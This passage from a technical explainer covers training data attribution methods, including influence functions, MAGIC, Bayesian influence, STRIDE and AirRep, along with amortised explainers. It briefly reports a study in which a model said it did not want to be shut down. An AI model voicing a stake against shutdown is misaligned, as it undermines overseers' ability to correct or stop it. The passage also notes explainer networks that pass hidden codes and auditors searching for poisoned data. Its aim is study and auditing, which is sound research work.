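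Training looks for the weights that minimise the total loss. At the minimum, the gradients of all the examples' losses add up to zero. Raising the importance of example $i$ by a small amount $\varepsilon$ adds $\varepsilon g_i$ to this sum, where $g_i$ is the gradient of that example's loss. The weights then have to move by some step $\delta$ until the sum is zero again. The curvature matrix $H$, also called the Hessian, gives the change in the total gradient for a small movement of the weights, so

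$$H\delta + \varepsilon g_i = 0, \qquad \delta = -\varepsilon H^{-1} g_i$$

The step changes the test loss by $g_{test}^\top \delta$, where $g_{test}$ is the gradient of the test loss. Dividing by $\varepsilon$ gives the influence function:

$$I_i = -\,g_{test}^\top H^{-1} g_i$$

The training gradient gives the direction in which the example pushes the weights. The inverse curvature determines how far they move, which is farther where the loss is flatter. The test gradient converts this movement into a change in the test loss. Removing the example means setting $\varepsilon$ to −1, so the predicted effect of removal is $-I_i$.

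### Removing the 6 from 1, 2 and 6

Suppose the model is a single number $\theta$ fitted to the values 1, 2 and 6, and the loss for each value $z$ is $\frac{1}{2}(\theta - z)^2$. The best $\theta$ is the mean, 3. For a test point of 4, the loss is $\frac{1}{2}(3-4)^2 = 0.5$. Removing the 6 lowers the mean to 1.5 and raises the test loss by 2.625, to $\frac{1}{2}(1.5-4)^2 = 3.125$.

The gradient of the 6's loss at $\theta = 3$ is 3 − 6 = −3. Each of the three values adds 1 to the curvature, so $H = 3$. The gradient of the test loss is 3 − 4 = −1. The formula predicts that removing the 6 will move $\theta$ by −3/3 = −1, from 3 to 2, and raise the test loss by (−1) × (−1) = 1.

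The prediction has the right sign but is less than half the true size, for two reasons. First, the formula uses the curvature from before the removal. Without the 6, the curvature is 2, and a step of −3/2 would have led to the correct mean of 1.5. Second, the formula treats the test loss as linear in $\theta$, although the loss rises increasingly fast as $\theta$ moves away from 4.

Both errors are small when the change is small. If the importance of the 6 falls by only a tenth, the test loss rises by 0.109, and the formula predicts 0.1. This kind of error therefore matters much less for a single example in a large training set, such as one document out of ten million.

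The effect of removing a group of examples is harder to predict than the effect of removing one. With training values of 1, 2 and 6, removing the 1 lowers the test loss by 0.5, and removing the 2 lowers it by 0.375. But removing both leaves only the 6 and raises the test loss by 1.5. Adding the two single effects would predict a decrease of 0.875, which has the wrong sign even though both effects are exact. Most attribution methods add up scores in this way.

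### Influence functions for large language models

Until 2023, researchers had applied influence functions only to models with at most a few hundred million parameters, because they had to invert the curvature matrix and calculate a gradient for every candidate training example. Anthropic's *Tracing model outputs to the training data* (2023) describes how Roger Grosse and colleagues at the company reduced the computation needed for both steps and studied models with up to 52 billion parameters.

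They approximated the curvature with EK-FAC. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so its curvature matrix has a trillion entries. EK-FAC ignores interactions between layers and builds each layer's matrix out of two much smaller ones, here 1,000 by 1,000 each, which a computer can invert easily. It then corrects the amount of curvature along each of the main directions. In *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2025) point out that more data can't remove the approximation error, because the error comes from the assumed form of the matrix.

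The most influential texts became more abstract as models grew. When a model wrote that it didn't want to be shut down, the top texts for the 810-million-parameter model shared phrases such as "continue existing" but were otherwise irrelevant. For the 52-billion-parameter model, they were about survival instinct and humanlike emotions in AI. When the prompt and response were translated into Korean and Turkish, the same English texts had considerably more influence in larger models than in smaller ones.

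A small fraction of the training data accounted for most of the influence on a typical response. But no single text had enough influence to account for a whole sentence, so the models did not seem to be reproducing individual texts.

Since EK-FAC treats layers separately, the influence score is a sum with one term for each layer $k$:

$$I_i \approx -\sum_k g_{test}^{(k)\top} \left(H^{(k)}\right)^{-1} g_i^{(k)}$$

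On average, every layer contributed about equally, but for individual responses the influence was often concentrated in certain layers. Influence through the lowest and highest layers tended to reflect detailed wording, while influence through the middle layers reflected more abstract themes. These layer-by-layer scores show which layers' weights carry an example's estimated effect. Unlike an attribution graph, they don't show how activations led to the response. They also leave out any effect that depends on weights in two layers changing together. Retraining a model of this size to check the scores would have cost far too much, so these findings depend on the quality of the approximation.

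### Why the formula can fail in deep networks

The derivation assumed that training had reached a minimum and that the curvature matrix has an inverse, but neither is usually true in deep networks. In the small network from the first section, doubling the weights into $h_1$ and halving the weight out of it leaves the output unchanged, so the loss is flat along that path and the matrix has no inverse. The usual remedy, *damping*, adds a constant to the curvature in every direction. Kreer and colleagues note that this is equivalent to penalising any movement away from the trained weights.

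In 2021, Samyadeep Basu and colleagues reported that influence estimates are fragile in deep networks, particularly larger ones, and that making them more accurate requires training with strong regularisation (penalties that keep the weights small). In 2022, Juhan Bae and colleagues raised the more basic objection that, in deep networks, the formula describes a small shift around the model's existing weights rather than the effect of retraining without the example. Retraining starts from the beginning and can produce very different weights.

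Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning*, found evidence for this objection in small image classifiers. They compared estimates of an example's influence with the actual effect of training the finished model on it for one more step, and with the actual effect of retraining without it. The estimates correlated with the effect of the extra step but not with the effect of retraining.

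Nguyen and colleagues' main finding was that the effect of leaving out an example and retraining is itself very noisy. Two training runs on the same data produce different models, because the initial weights and the order of the examples are random. The researchers trained networks on 150 images of digits or 500 small photographs, with and without each image, and repeated this with ten random seeds. They tested whether leaving out an image had a consistent effect on each test image. When the initial weights varied, the average p-value (the probability of seeing an effect this large from noise alone) was 0.331 for digits and 0.692 for photographs. Researchers usually require 0.05 or less. The test probably understates the noise, because they counted every pairing of a model trained with the image and one trained without it as a separate observation.

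The initial weights caused more of this noise than the order of the data. When only the order varied, the average p-value fell to 0.025 for digits but stayed at 0.487 for photographs. Larger networks were noisier. For a vision transformer, the average p-value for digits was 0.786 even with the same initial weights.

Some pairs of training and test images showed a consistent effect across seeds, and Nguyen and colleagues recommend relying on attribution only for such pairs. But identifying them requires the repeated retraining that attribution is supposed to avoid. The experiments used tiny datasets, in which a single image should matter more than a single document does in a language model's training set.

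### Comparing estimates with retrained models

Removing one example is therefore a poor way to test an attribution method, because the true effect is often too small to measure. The usual test, the *linear datamodeling score* (LDS), removes many examples at once. Researchers draw random subsets $S_1, S_2, \dots$ of the training data, retrain the model without each one, and record the real change in the test loss, $\Delta(S_j)$. The predicted change is the sum of the predicted effects $\hat{\Delta}_i$ of the removed examples. The score is the rank correlation $\rho$ between the two, averaged over many test questions:

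$$\mathrm{LDS} = \rho\left(\Big[\sum_{i \in S_j} \hat{\Delta}_i\Big]_j,\ \big[\Delta(S_j)\big]_j\right)$$

A score of 1 means the predictions rank the retrained models in exactly the right order, and a score of 0 means the predictions are no better than guesses.

The LDS depends only on the order of the predictions, not their size. In the example above, the formula predicts that removing the 6, the 2 and the 1 will cause changes of 1, −0.33 and −0.67, while the real changes are 2.625, −0.375 and −0.5. The order is the same, so the rank correlation is 1, even though the largest prediction is far too small.

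### Differentiating through the whole training run

Ilyas and Engstrom avoid computing the inverse curvature by differentiating the training process. Training is a series of updates, each turning the current weights and a batch of examples into new weights. Their method, MAGIC, starts from the final test loss and works backward through the updates. At each one, it calculates how a small change in an example's importance would have altered the new weights, and how that would have affected that loss. Adding these effects over all the updates gives the exact influence function. The calculation doesn't require training to have reached a minimum.

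They also fix the random seed. If $\hat{f}$ is a method's prediction and $f$ is the result of retraining, the expected error is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat{f} - f)^2\big] = \big(\hat{f} - \mathbb{E}[f]\big)^2 + \mathrm{Var}(f)$$

The last term is the variation between seeds, which no method can predict from the data. It disappears if every retrained model has the same initial weights and data order. MAGIC therefore predicts how a particular training run would have turned out with different data. To predict what a new run would do on average, researchers would have to repeat the calculation for several seeds.

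With 1% of the training data removed, MAGIC had an LDS of 0.96 on an image classifier, compared with about 0.25 for earlier methods. On Google's language model Gemma-2B, it reached 0.97, while the earlier methods did no better than guessing. MAGIC's predictions were also about the right size, while those of EK-FAC and another earlier method, TRAK, were off by at least a factor of ten. The comparison favours MAGIC somewhat, because the earlier methods were not designed to predict the result for a single seed, but it is still strong evidence that their poor results came mostly from their approximations. MAGIC addresses both Basu's and Bae's objections, because it needs no inverse curvature and its predictions match full retraining from the same starting point, though it does not solve the problem of seed noise.

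Even an exact influence function describes only small changes. For the values 1, 2 and 6, it would predict the same rise of 1 as before. Accordingly, MAGIC's LDS fell as more data was removed.

The method also requires *smooth* training, in which a small change in the data has a predictable effect on the result. Many standard training procedures are not smooth. One workaround is to train normally for a few hundred steps and start the attribution from there, but this ignores the influence of the earliest data. The test on Gemma-2B covered only fine-tuning of a small set of added weights, not pretraining.

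MAGIC needs three to five times as much compute as training the model, and it needs this again for each test question. For a single question about the image classifier, it took 15 minutes on one GPU, while the earlier methods took 20 to 100 times as long. However, the earlier methods need hardly any more compute as the number of questions grows.

Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, reduce this cost by combining questions. A backward run can start from a weighted sum of test losses, such as twice the first minus the second, and it then returns the same weighted sum of their influence scores. The researchers choose a limited number of sums and use the results to estimate the scores for every question. They tested their method, SPELL, on 500 questions, with an image classifier and with a 92-million-parameter language model fine-tuned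 on short stories. With 1% of the data removed, the LDS was:

| Backward runs | Image classifier | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| 50 (SPELL) | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| 100 (SPELL) | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| 500 (MAGIC) | 0.91 | 0.995 |

Using a fifth of the runs therefore gives roughly half the score. This was better than any other method tested with the same amount of compute, but it loses most of the accuracy that made MAGIC attractive.

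Chen and colleagues also designed a method, MAGE, to reproduce the full table of influence scores as closely as possible. With 100 runs on the image classifier, MAGE captured about 97% of the table's squared size, but its LDS was only 0.34. Questions with large influence scores account for most of that squared size, while the LDS counts every question equally.

### Sampling nearby models

Kreer and colleagues replace the inverse curvature with random sampling. They start from the trained weights and take many noisy training steps, with a penalty that pulls the weights back towards the starting point. Along the way, they record the loss on each training example, $\ell_i$, and on each test question, $\phi$. The *Bayesian influence function* is the negative covariance between the two:

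$$\mathrm{BIF}_i = -\mathrm{Cov}(\ell_i, \phi)$$

If the two losses tend to rise and fall together, giving the training example more weight should lower the test loss. Flat directions no longer cause problems because nothing has to be inverted. In simple models, the result is close to that of the classical formula. For the values 1, 2 and 6, with no penalty, it predicts that removing the 6 will raise the test loss by 1.06, compared with 1 under the classical formula. Both are far below the true rise of 2.625.

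On an image classifier with two million parameters, the method's LDS was about the same as EK-FAC's. On Pythia-14M, a small language model fine-tuned on Wikipedia, the method scored 0.110, compared with 0.221 for EK-FAC. Multiplying the two gradients together and ignoring the curvature also did better, at 0.198. Kreer and colleagues searched widely over settings, and 0.110 was their best result. They attribute the low score to the difficulty of sampling well in language models.

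The Bayesian method's main advantage is speed on large models when there are few questions, because it doesn't have to estimate the curvature before scoring, as EK-FAC does. With 400 training texts and 18 questions, it was about 100 times faster than EK-FAC on the largest models tested, which had up to 2.8 billion parameters. It can also measure the influence of one token on another, and it linked "She" with the French "elle" and "3" with "three". At the ICLR conference in 2026, Kreer and colleagues reported that the method was limited to about 50 million tokens of data and models of about 3 billion parameters.

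The Bayesian method deals with the missing inverse but not with Bae's objection, because its penalty keeps it close to the trained weights. It also doesn't remove seed noise. When the researchers repeated the image experiments with five different seeds, the LDS varied substantially, and the methods' scores tended to rise and fall together. They suggest that either the LDS is an unreliable measure or influence functions don't capture the true effect of individual examples.

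### Attribution across a pretraining dataset

Language models learn most of what they know in pretraining, from far more data than these experiments covered. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2025) searched a corpus of over 160 billion tokens for texts that influenced an 8-billion-parameter model, without narrowing down the data first. Such methods compress the gradient of every training text and store it in an index, so each new question requires only a search. The main drawback is storage, which Kreer and colleagues put at up to 87 terabytes for Chang and colleagues' method.

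When Chang and colleagues traced facts to training data, their method was the best at finding texts that influenced the model's answer. But BM25, a standard keyword search that doesn't use the model, was better at finding texts that state the fact. Some influential texts didn't state the fact but made the answer more likely by reinforcing common names or typical relations between things. So a text can influence an answer without being evidence for it, although influence and evidence overlapped more in larger models trained on more data.

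Dagli, Harrasse and colleagues (2026), in *STRIDE*, avoid storing gradients for every text. They assign each training example to several overlapping subsets at random. For each subset, they train a small add-on that shifts the model's predictions, improving them on the subset while leaving them mostly unchanged elsewhere. They then measure how much each add-on changes the loss on a test question. If $M$ records which examples are in which subsets and $y$ contains the measured changes, the influence scores $s$ should satisfy

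$$y \approx M s$$

The largest experiment had 1,000 subsets and 11.4 million examples, so many different sets of scores would fit the results. STRIDE therefore also penalises the total size of the scores, which leaves most of them at zero. This works if only a few examples matter for each question. In pretraining, STRIDE selected about 55 examples per question, but this is weak evidence that so few matter, because the penalty itself keeps the list short. Anthropic had found that a small fraction of the data accounts for most of the influence, but that the remaining influence is spread widely.

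On four models with 286 million to 1.38 billion parameters, STRIDE's average LDS was between 0.158 and 0.179. For the largest model, it averaged 0.167 and took 9.9 hours on one GPU to score 500 questions. Dagli and colleagues estimate that LoGRA, a gradient method, would take 52 hours and reach 0.114. STRIDE was the most accurate method they tested in pretraining, but its predictions correlated only weakly with the results of retraining. LDS also varied widely between questions, with a standard deviation of 0.131 for the largest model.

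Dagli and colleagues describe the add-ons as fitted to the results of retraining, but they don't use any retrained models to train them. Each add-on imitates a little extra training on a subset, so Bae's distinction between a local change and full retraining also applies here. In another test, they fine-tuned a model on data that included copies of maths problems from a benchmark, then tried to trace its answers back to those copies. STRIDE found 33% of the copies and LoGRA found 62%. Together they found 74%, so STRIDE picks up some influence that gradients miss.

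These LDS figures are not directly comparable with MAGIC's 0.97. Ilyas and Engstrom tested MAGIC on fine-tuning, with a fixed seed and only 1% of the data removed, whereas Kreer and colleagues retrained Pythia-14M on random halves of the data. Kreer and colleagues also rank the test texts within each retrained model, while Ilyas and Engstrom rank the retrained models separately for each test question. Comparisons within a single paper are more informative. For example, in Dagli and colleagues' fine-tuning experiments, STRIDE had the highest LDS on two of four datasets and scored lower than AirRep, a network trained to predict influence, on the other two.

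## Networks trained to predict influence scores

Most of the attribution methods described so far repeat a slow calculation for each new question or example. *Amortisation* avoids this by running the calculation on some cases and training a network to predict the result for the rest. If one calculation takes a minute, a million take almost two years, but 10,000 take about a week. The network's predictions then have to be accurate for the other 990,000 cases.

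### Learning from noisy measurements

Exact measurements often take too much computation, even for the training cases. Covert, Kim and colleagues (2024) showed in *Stochastic Amortization* that rough estimates are good enough if their errors average out to zero. Suppose the true value for a case is 4, and a quick estimate gives 1 or 7 with equal probability. The prediction with the lowest average squared error is 4, so a network trained on many such estimates moves towards the right answer, even though every estimate is off by 3.

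In general, let $a$ be the true value, $\tilde{a}$ the noisy estimate and $f$ the network's prediction. If the estimates are right on average, then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(f - \tilde{a})^2\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[(f - a)^2\big] + \mathrm{Var}(\tilde{a})$$

Training can't change the last term, so lowering the loss also lowers the true error. A network rarely gets several estimates for the same case, but similar cases tend to have similar values, so the errors in their estimates can cancel out.

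If the quick estimate gave 3 or 9 instead, the network would learn the average, 6, and more training data wouldn't help. Random errors do less harm. The network needs more estimates or more training steps, although extreme noise can still stop it from learning.

Covert and colleagues tested this on *data valuation*, which scores a training example by how much it improves a model's accuracy, on average, when added to random subsets of the data. They estimated each CIFAR-10 image's score from only five sampled subsets. These estimates had a correlation of 0.58 with near-exact scores, while the predictions of a network trained on them had a correlation of 0.81. The network was almost as accurate on images it had not been trained on, though these also came from CIFAR-10. On tabular data, the benefit was small with 250 examples and grew as the number rose toward 10,000.

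Training data attribution has both random and systematic errors. *f-INE* (2026) describes examples that look critical in one training run and irrelevant in the next. This noise can average out if the network is trained on measurements from many runs, but if they all come from one run, the network learns that run's peculiarities. Influence functions often have systematic errors. With the values 1, 2 and 6, for example, the formula always underestimates the effect of removing the 6, and a network trained on such scores would learn to underestimate it too.

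### Explaining inputs in a single pass

Researchers first used amortisation widely to explain which inputs mattered to a model. A common measure is the *Shapley value*, which game theorists developed to divide a team's winnings among its members. For a model, an input's Shapley value is the average change in the output when that input is added, over all the orders in which the inputs could be added. Take the small network from the first section at $x = (1, 3)$, and let 0 stand for a missing input. The output is 0 with neither input, −4 with only $x_1$, 6 with only $x_2$ and 8 with both. Adding $x_1$ changes the output by −4 if it comes first and by 2 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is −1. Adding $x_2$ changes the output by 6 or 12, so its value is 9. The earlier breakdown gave 2 for $x_1$ and 6 for $x_2$. Both breakdowns add up to 8, but the Shapley value for $x_2$ includes its effect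 in keeping $h_2$ switched off.

Calculating Shapley values exactly requires the model's output for every subset of the inputs. With 12 inputs there are 4,096 subsets, and with 60 there are more than a billion billion. KernelSHAP, a popular approximation, samples some of the subsets, but it has to start again for each prediction.

Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *FastSHAP*, trained a network to output all the Shapley values at once. They needed no Shapley values as training targets, because Shapley values are also the solution to a fitting problem. They are the scores whose sums best match the model's outputs on subsets of the inputs, under a particular weighting of the subsets. If $v_x(s)$ is the model's output with only the inputs in $s$ present, and $\phi_i$ is the network's score for input $i$, the loss is

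$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x,s}\Big[\big(v_x(s) - v_x(\varnothing) - \sum_{i \in s} \phi_i(x;\theta)\big)^2\Big]$$

The scores also have to add up to the difference between the outputs with all the inputs and with none. In the example above, scores of −4 and 6 exactly match the effect of each input on its own, but they add up to 2 instead of 8. Adding half of the missing 6 to each score gives −1 and 9, the Shapley values. FastSHAP corrects the scores its network predicts in the same way.

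On data from news articles, census records and company bankruptcies, KernelSHAP needed 1,200 to 2,000 runs of the model per prediction to match FastSHAP's accuracy from one pass through the explainer. This comparison leaves out the compute used to train the explainer, which is worthwhile only if there are many predictions to explain. Covert and colleagues later reached similar accuracy with the same compute by training directly on noisy Shapley estimates. With 512 KernelSHAP samples per training image, their network was about as accurate as KernelSHAP with 10,000 to 40,000 samples. When they used an estimator with a systematic error, the network did poorly, as their theory predicts.

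Even exact Shapley values depend on how a missing input is defined. Most classifiers can't run on partial inputs, so FastSHAP normally uses another network, trained to predict the classifier's output from the remaining inputs. The scores then reflect the information in each input, even if the classifier doesn't use that input directly. If a classifier uses someone's income but ignores their postcode, the postcode can still get a nonzero score because it helps to predict income.

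### When the selection gives away the answer

Other explainers select a few parts of the input and hide the rest. In a method called L2X, a *selector* network receives the whole input and chooses which parts to keep, and a *predictor* network predicts the answer from those parts. The two networks train together, and a selection counts as good if the predictor gets the answer right.

The selector can pass the answer to the predictor through its choice of pixels. Suppose it keeps only the top-left pixel when it recognises a dog and only the top-right pixel when it recognises a cat. The predictor can then classify every picture correctly from the position of the pixel, without using its colour. The resulting explanation would wrongly identify the top-left corner as what makes the picture a dog.

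In *Have We Learned to Explain?*, Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) found this in practice. When they allowed L2X to keep only one pixel from each picture of a handwritten digit, it still named the digit correctly 96.0% of the time. They also proved that such codes are the best solution to the training objective under some conditions. The ideal selector never keeps more than one input if the inputs fully determine the answer, there are at least as many inputs as possible answers, and each selected input carries a penalty.

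A selector can also leave out an input that matters in every case. Suppose a patient's risk depends on a heart scan when troponin, a marker of heart injury, is high, and on a chest X-ray when troponin is normal. The selector can keep only the scan when troponin is high and only the X-ray when it is normal, and the predictor can infer the troponin level from that choice. Troponin then never appears in an explanation, although it affects the result for every patient.

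Jethani and colleagues propose a check called EVAL-X, which trains a separate evaluator on inputs with parts hidden at random, so that the pattern of hidden parts carries no information about the answer. If the evaluator can't predict the answer from the selector's choices, the selector and predictor were probably using a code. Dingeto's test for natural language autoencoders works the same way, swapping in a reconstructor trained separately from the verbalizer.

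One weakness of the evaluator is that its predictions from single pixels are extrapolations. During training, it sees each input with a probability of one half. A standard digit image has 784 pixels, so the evaluator trains on images with around 392 of them visible and almost never on images with just one. FastSHAP uses a different method to keep the explainer from passing on an answer through its choice of inputs, which is to draw the training subsets at random.

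### Predicting what a change to a layer would do

The same approach works for the inside of a model. Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, used existing interpretability methods to produce the answers to three kinds of question, and fine-tuned language models to predict them:

- What does a feature respond to? The explainer receives the direction of a sparse autoencoder feature as if it were a word, and has to produce the feature's label from Neuronpedia.
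- What would replacing an activation do? The target model completes "Paris is the capital of", and the researchers replace some of its activations with ones from a sentence about Rome. The explainer receives the replacement activation and has to predict whether the answer changes, and to what.
- Did part of the prompt matter? The target model answers a multiple-choice question that ends with a hint such as "Hint: B". The explainer has to predict the answer without the hint.

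The second and third questions used Qwen3-8B as the target. A trained copy of Qwen correctly predicted the full result of replacing an activation 64.0% of the time, compared with 54.1% for a trained Llama 3.1 8B and 5.0% for Qwen without this training. For the result of removing the hint, the figures were 83.4%, 58.1% and 8.9%. Qwen without this training predicted a change in only 8.6% of cases, although the researchers had chosen the questions so that about half the answers changed. This fits earlier findings that models' explanations rarely mention the hints they used.

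For feature descriptions, the target was Llama 3.1 8B. The table shows how closely each explainer's descriptions matched the known labels, as rated by a language model. It also shows how well descriptions of whole activations predicted where similar activations occur, measured as a correlation:

| Explainer | Match with feature labels | Score on whole activations |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (the target itself) | 76.2% | 0.50 |
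| Llama 3 8B | 77.0% | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 77.1% | 0.47 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74.1% | 0.34 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.3% | 0.21 |
| Label of the most similar training feature | 58.5% | 0.39 |

Llama and Qwen each explained themselves better than the other model explained them, so general skill at explaining can't fully account for the difference. Li and colleagues call this advantage *privileged access* to a model's own internals. But close relatives of the target explained its features about as well as the target itself did, so much of the advantage probably comes from using similar vectors. The 70-billion-parameter Llama needed an extra matrix to convert the target's activations to its own format. This Llama's match with the labels rose from 63.9% with a randomly initialized matrix to 74.1% when the researchers first trained the matrix to line up the two models' activations.

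Similar vectors can't explain the result for hints, because the explainer received only text. A copy of Qwen has another advantage here, because it can answer the question itself to predict what Qwen would answer without the hint. The prediction may be right, but it doesn't show how Qwen reached the answer.

The saving is also much larger for some questions than for others. Labelling a feature takes many passages of text and several language models, so a good prediction saves a lot of work. With only 0.8% of the training features, the Llama explainer reached 71 to 89% of its final scores, compared with 24 to 66% for Qwen. Replacing an activation, however, takes only one more run of the target model, so an explainer of the same size saves little computation, and it is wrong about a third of the time. Li and colleagues recommend checking such explanations against real experiments when the stakes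 are high.

The trained Llama's descriptions of features also predicted the features' activity slightly better than the labels it had learned from, scoring 0.45 compared with 0.43. Covert and colleagues found a similar improvement over noisy estimates.

### Predicting the effect of training data

For training data, the most direct targets come from retraining. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Training Data Attribution with Representational Optimization*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-0.5B about 10,000 times, each time on a different subset of 1,000 examples, and measured the loss on a large set of test examples. They used the results to train AirRep, a text encoder with 30 million parameters. It turns each text $z$ into a vector $e(z)$ of 384 numbers. The predicted benefit of a group of training examples $S$ for a test example $x$ is

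$$f(x, S) = e(x)^\top \sum_{i \in S} \alpha_i\, e(z_i), \qquad \alpha_i = \frac{\exp\left(|e(x)^\top e(z_i)|\right)}{\sum_{j \in S} \exp\left(|e(x)^\top e(z_j)|\right)}$$

The weights $\alpha_i$ let a few relevant examples count for more than many irrelevant ones. If two training examples have products of 2 and 0 with the test example, their weights are 0.88 and 0.12, and the group's score is 1.76 instead of the 1 that a plain average would give.

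AirRep learns to give the higher score to whichever of two subsets led to a lower loss in retraining. The researchers ignore pairs with almost equal losses, because random variation could easily have reversed their order.

On four datasets kept out of training, AirRep's average linear datamodeling score (LDS) was 0.262. The best gradient method, LoGRA, scored 0.185, and the same text encoder without AirRep's training scored 0.077. Without the weights $\alpha_i$, AirRep scored 0.198. AirRep was also about 80 times faster than LoGRA and needed about a fiftieth of the storage. It scored far higher than LoGRA on two of the datasets, but on Tulu, a mixture of instruction data, it scored 0.151 to LoGRA's 0.149.

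Sun and colleagues estimate that AirRep makes up for the compute used to train it after scoring about 475,000 examples. But this estimate is for a version trained on about a hundredth of the data and compared with a smaller, less accurate form of LoGRA. The full version would take longer to make up for its training compute unless researchers reuse it for other models.

It seems possible to reuse a predictor trained on one model for other models. AirRep learned only from the 0.5-billion-parameter model, but its predictions for Qwen models with up to 7 billion parameters were about as good as those of the best gradient methods. However, AirRep takes only the texts as input, so it gives the same scores for every model, even if two models learned different things from the same example. The tests also covered only fine-tuning and one family of models.

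### Cheaper targets and targets that go stale

Yu, Das and Xiong (2024), in *MATES*, used a much cheaper measurement to choose pretraining data. They take the model as it is partway through training, train it for one more step on a single text $x$, and measure how much the loss on a reference task falls:

$$I(x) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{ref}}(\text{model}) - \mathcal{L}_{\text{ref}}(\text{model after one step on } x)$$

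BERT-base, a small language model, learns to predict this value from the text. It then scores the whole collection, and the researchers sample a fifth of the texts for the next stage, favouring those with high scores. After 10,000 training steps, they make new measurements and update BERT.

When the researchers kept updating BERT, its predictions had a correlation of about 0.7 with new measurements at 40,000 steps, but the correlation was always below 0.5 if BERT had learned from only one fixed stage of training. Yu and colleagues also give examples of texts whose value changed, such as a Wikipedia passage about American football that ranked near the top of 80,000 texts at 20,000 steps but around 23,000th at 30,000 steps. The drop in correlation is more convincing than such examples, which are weak evidence because a text picked for its extreme score will usually fall back on the next measurement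 if the scores are noisy.

Choosing data this way raised average accuracy on nine tasks from 44.5% to 45.8% for a model with 410 million parameters, and from 46.4% to 47.5% for one with a billion. For the larger model, selection used 11.5% of the total compute, and the model matched the accuracy of random selection with 43.3% of the compute. The effect of a single extra training step is a limited measure of influence, though. Nguyen and colleagues found with small classifiers that it can differ greatly from the effect of retraining without an example. It also measures each text separately, so it misses texts that help only in combination.

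MATES and AirRep seem to disagree about whether influence scores carry over from one model to another, but the two methods measure different things, so their results don't necessarily conflict. The results may also differ because AirRep's tests used models that had finished pretraining and learned from similar data, while a model partway through pretraining is still changing quickly.

*Neural Networks for Learnable and Scalable Influence Estimation of Instruction Fine-Tuning Data* (Agarwal and Hakkani-Tür, 2025) introduces NN-CIFT, a tiny network with 204,900 parameters that is trained to predict the scores produced by existing methods. It receives a text encoder's vectors for two examples and predicts how useful one is for the other. The researchers compute real scores only for pairs drawn from 5% of the training examples and 5% of the target examples, or 0.25% of all pairs, and the network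 predicts the rest. For DELIFT, a method that runs a language model on pairs of examples, this cut the time from almost 19 hours to less than four minutes, not counting the text encoder.

The average squared error was 0.067 on a scale from 0 to 1, which Agarwal and Hakkani-Tür describe as low. That is a typical error of about 0.26. If the true scores were spread evenly, guessing 0.5 every time would give an average squared error of 0.083. Most of the true scores are close together, so a constant guess can do even better. The researchers compared the network only with random guesses and with always predicting 0.

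The scores were still useful for choosing data. In one test, Agarwal and Hakkani-Tür fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 30% of the examples and measured how many words its answers shared with the reference answers. The result was 55.9 with the network's choices, 55.6 with DELIFT's own and 41.7 with a random choice. The network must therefore have learned something about which examples are useful, even if its individual scores are inaccurate. Its error was about the same for new examples, but these came from the same dataset, and the researchers left tests on other kinds of data to future work.

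### Storing each example's effect

A network isn't the only way to move the expensive work to before anyone asks a question. Ma and Nyarko (2025), in *Scalable Data Attribution via Forward-Only Test-Time Inference*, prepare each training example separately. Starting from the trained model, they take a number of further training steps with the example weighted slightly more, and repeat this with it weighted slightly less. They store the two resulting changes in the weights, $\Delta^+$ and $\Delta^-$. To measure the example's influence on a question $q$, they run the model with each change and compare the outputs:

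$$s = \frac{F(q;\, \theta + \Delta^+) - F(q;\, \theta + \Delta^-)}{2\varepsilon/N}$$

Here $F$ is the output to be explained, $\varepsilon$ is the change in the example's weight and $N$ is the number of training examples. With enough steps, the result approaches the classical influence function with damping, without the need to invert the curvature matrix. In a simple model where each step covers half the remaining distance, ten steps would cover 99.9% of the initial distance. In the paper's experiments, accuracy levelled off after about 200 steps.

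This method doesn't train a predictor, so it avoids the errors that a predictor can make on unusual examples. But it has the other limits of influence functions, and every new training example needs its own simulation. Each question also takes two runs of the model per candidate example, so searching ten million documents would take 20 million runs, whereas AirRep can compare the question with stored vectors. Each $\Delta$ also takes a lot of storage, because it contains as many numbers as the model has weights. The method therefore suits cases with few candidates, such as working out how much a publisher's articles contributed to a model's answers, which is one of the uses Ma and Nyarko have in mind.

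The method was tested only on a digit classifier with 110,000 weights, where its LDS was 0.49. Its scores had a correlation of just 0.022 with the effect of removing single examples, but that effect is very noisy, and the other methods in the benchmark did no better.

### Rare and unfamiliar examples

A trained predictor can't be more faithful than its targets allow. The methods NN-CIFT imitates include LESS, which compares gradients. When Sun and colleagues tested LESS against retrained models, its average LDS was 0.162. A network that reproduced LESS perfectly would get the same score, but its error relative to LESS would be zero, so reporting only that error would hide the problem.

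A low average error can also hide the failures that matter most. Suppose one training text in 1,000 has an influence of 1 and all the others have an influence of 0.1. A network that predicts 0.1 for every text has an average squared error of only 0.0008, but it misses the one text an auditor is looking for. Agarwal and Hakkani-Tür found that extreme scores are rare in real data too. They give this as a reason a small network can predict the scores, but it also leaves the network few influential examples to learn from.

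These networks may also do worse on examples unlike their training data. Using data labelled as safe or unsafe, Sun and colleagues tested how often the training example that AirRep ranked highest had the same label as the test example. The labels matched 87.2% of the time, compared with 90.6% for the text encoder AirRep started from. They suggest that AirRep did worse because its own training conversations contained no harmful content. But on the same data, AirRep's LDS was much higher than the original encoder's, at 0.461 compared with 0.268.

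Auditors often look for this kind of example, such as poisoned texts or rare instructions that cause harmful behaviour. They can directly measure the influence of the examples the network ranks highest, which would expose false alarms but not the examples it ranks too low. Measuring a random sample of the rest would rarely help, because if one text in 1,000 is harmful, a sample of 100 has only about a 10% chance of including one.

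## Linking a model's internal features to its training data

Attribution graphs show which features led to an output, but not how the model came to have those features. In the Dallas example, the graph shows that the model used Texas features but doesn't identify any text it learned about Texas from. Training data attribution lists influential texts without showing what they changed inside the model, so people have to read the texts and guess. Researchers have begun to connect the two methods by measuring how training examples influence a feature instead of an output.

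### Replacing the test loss with a feature

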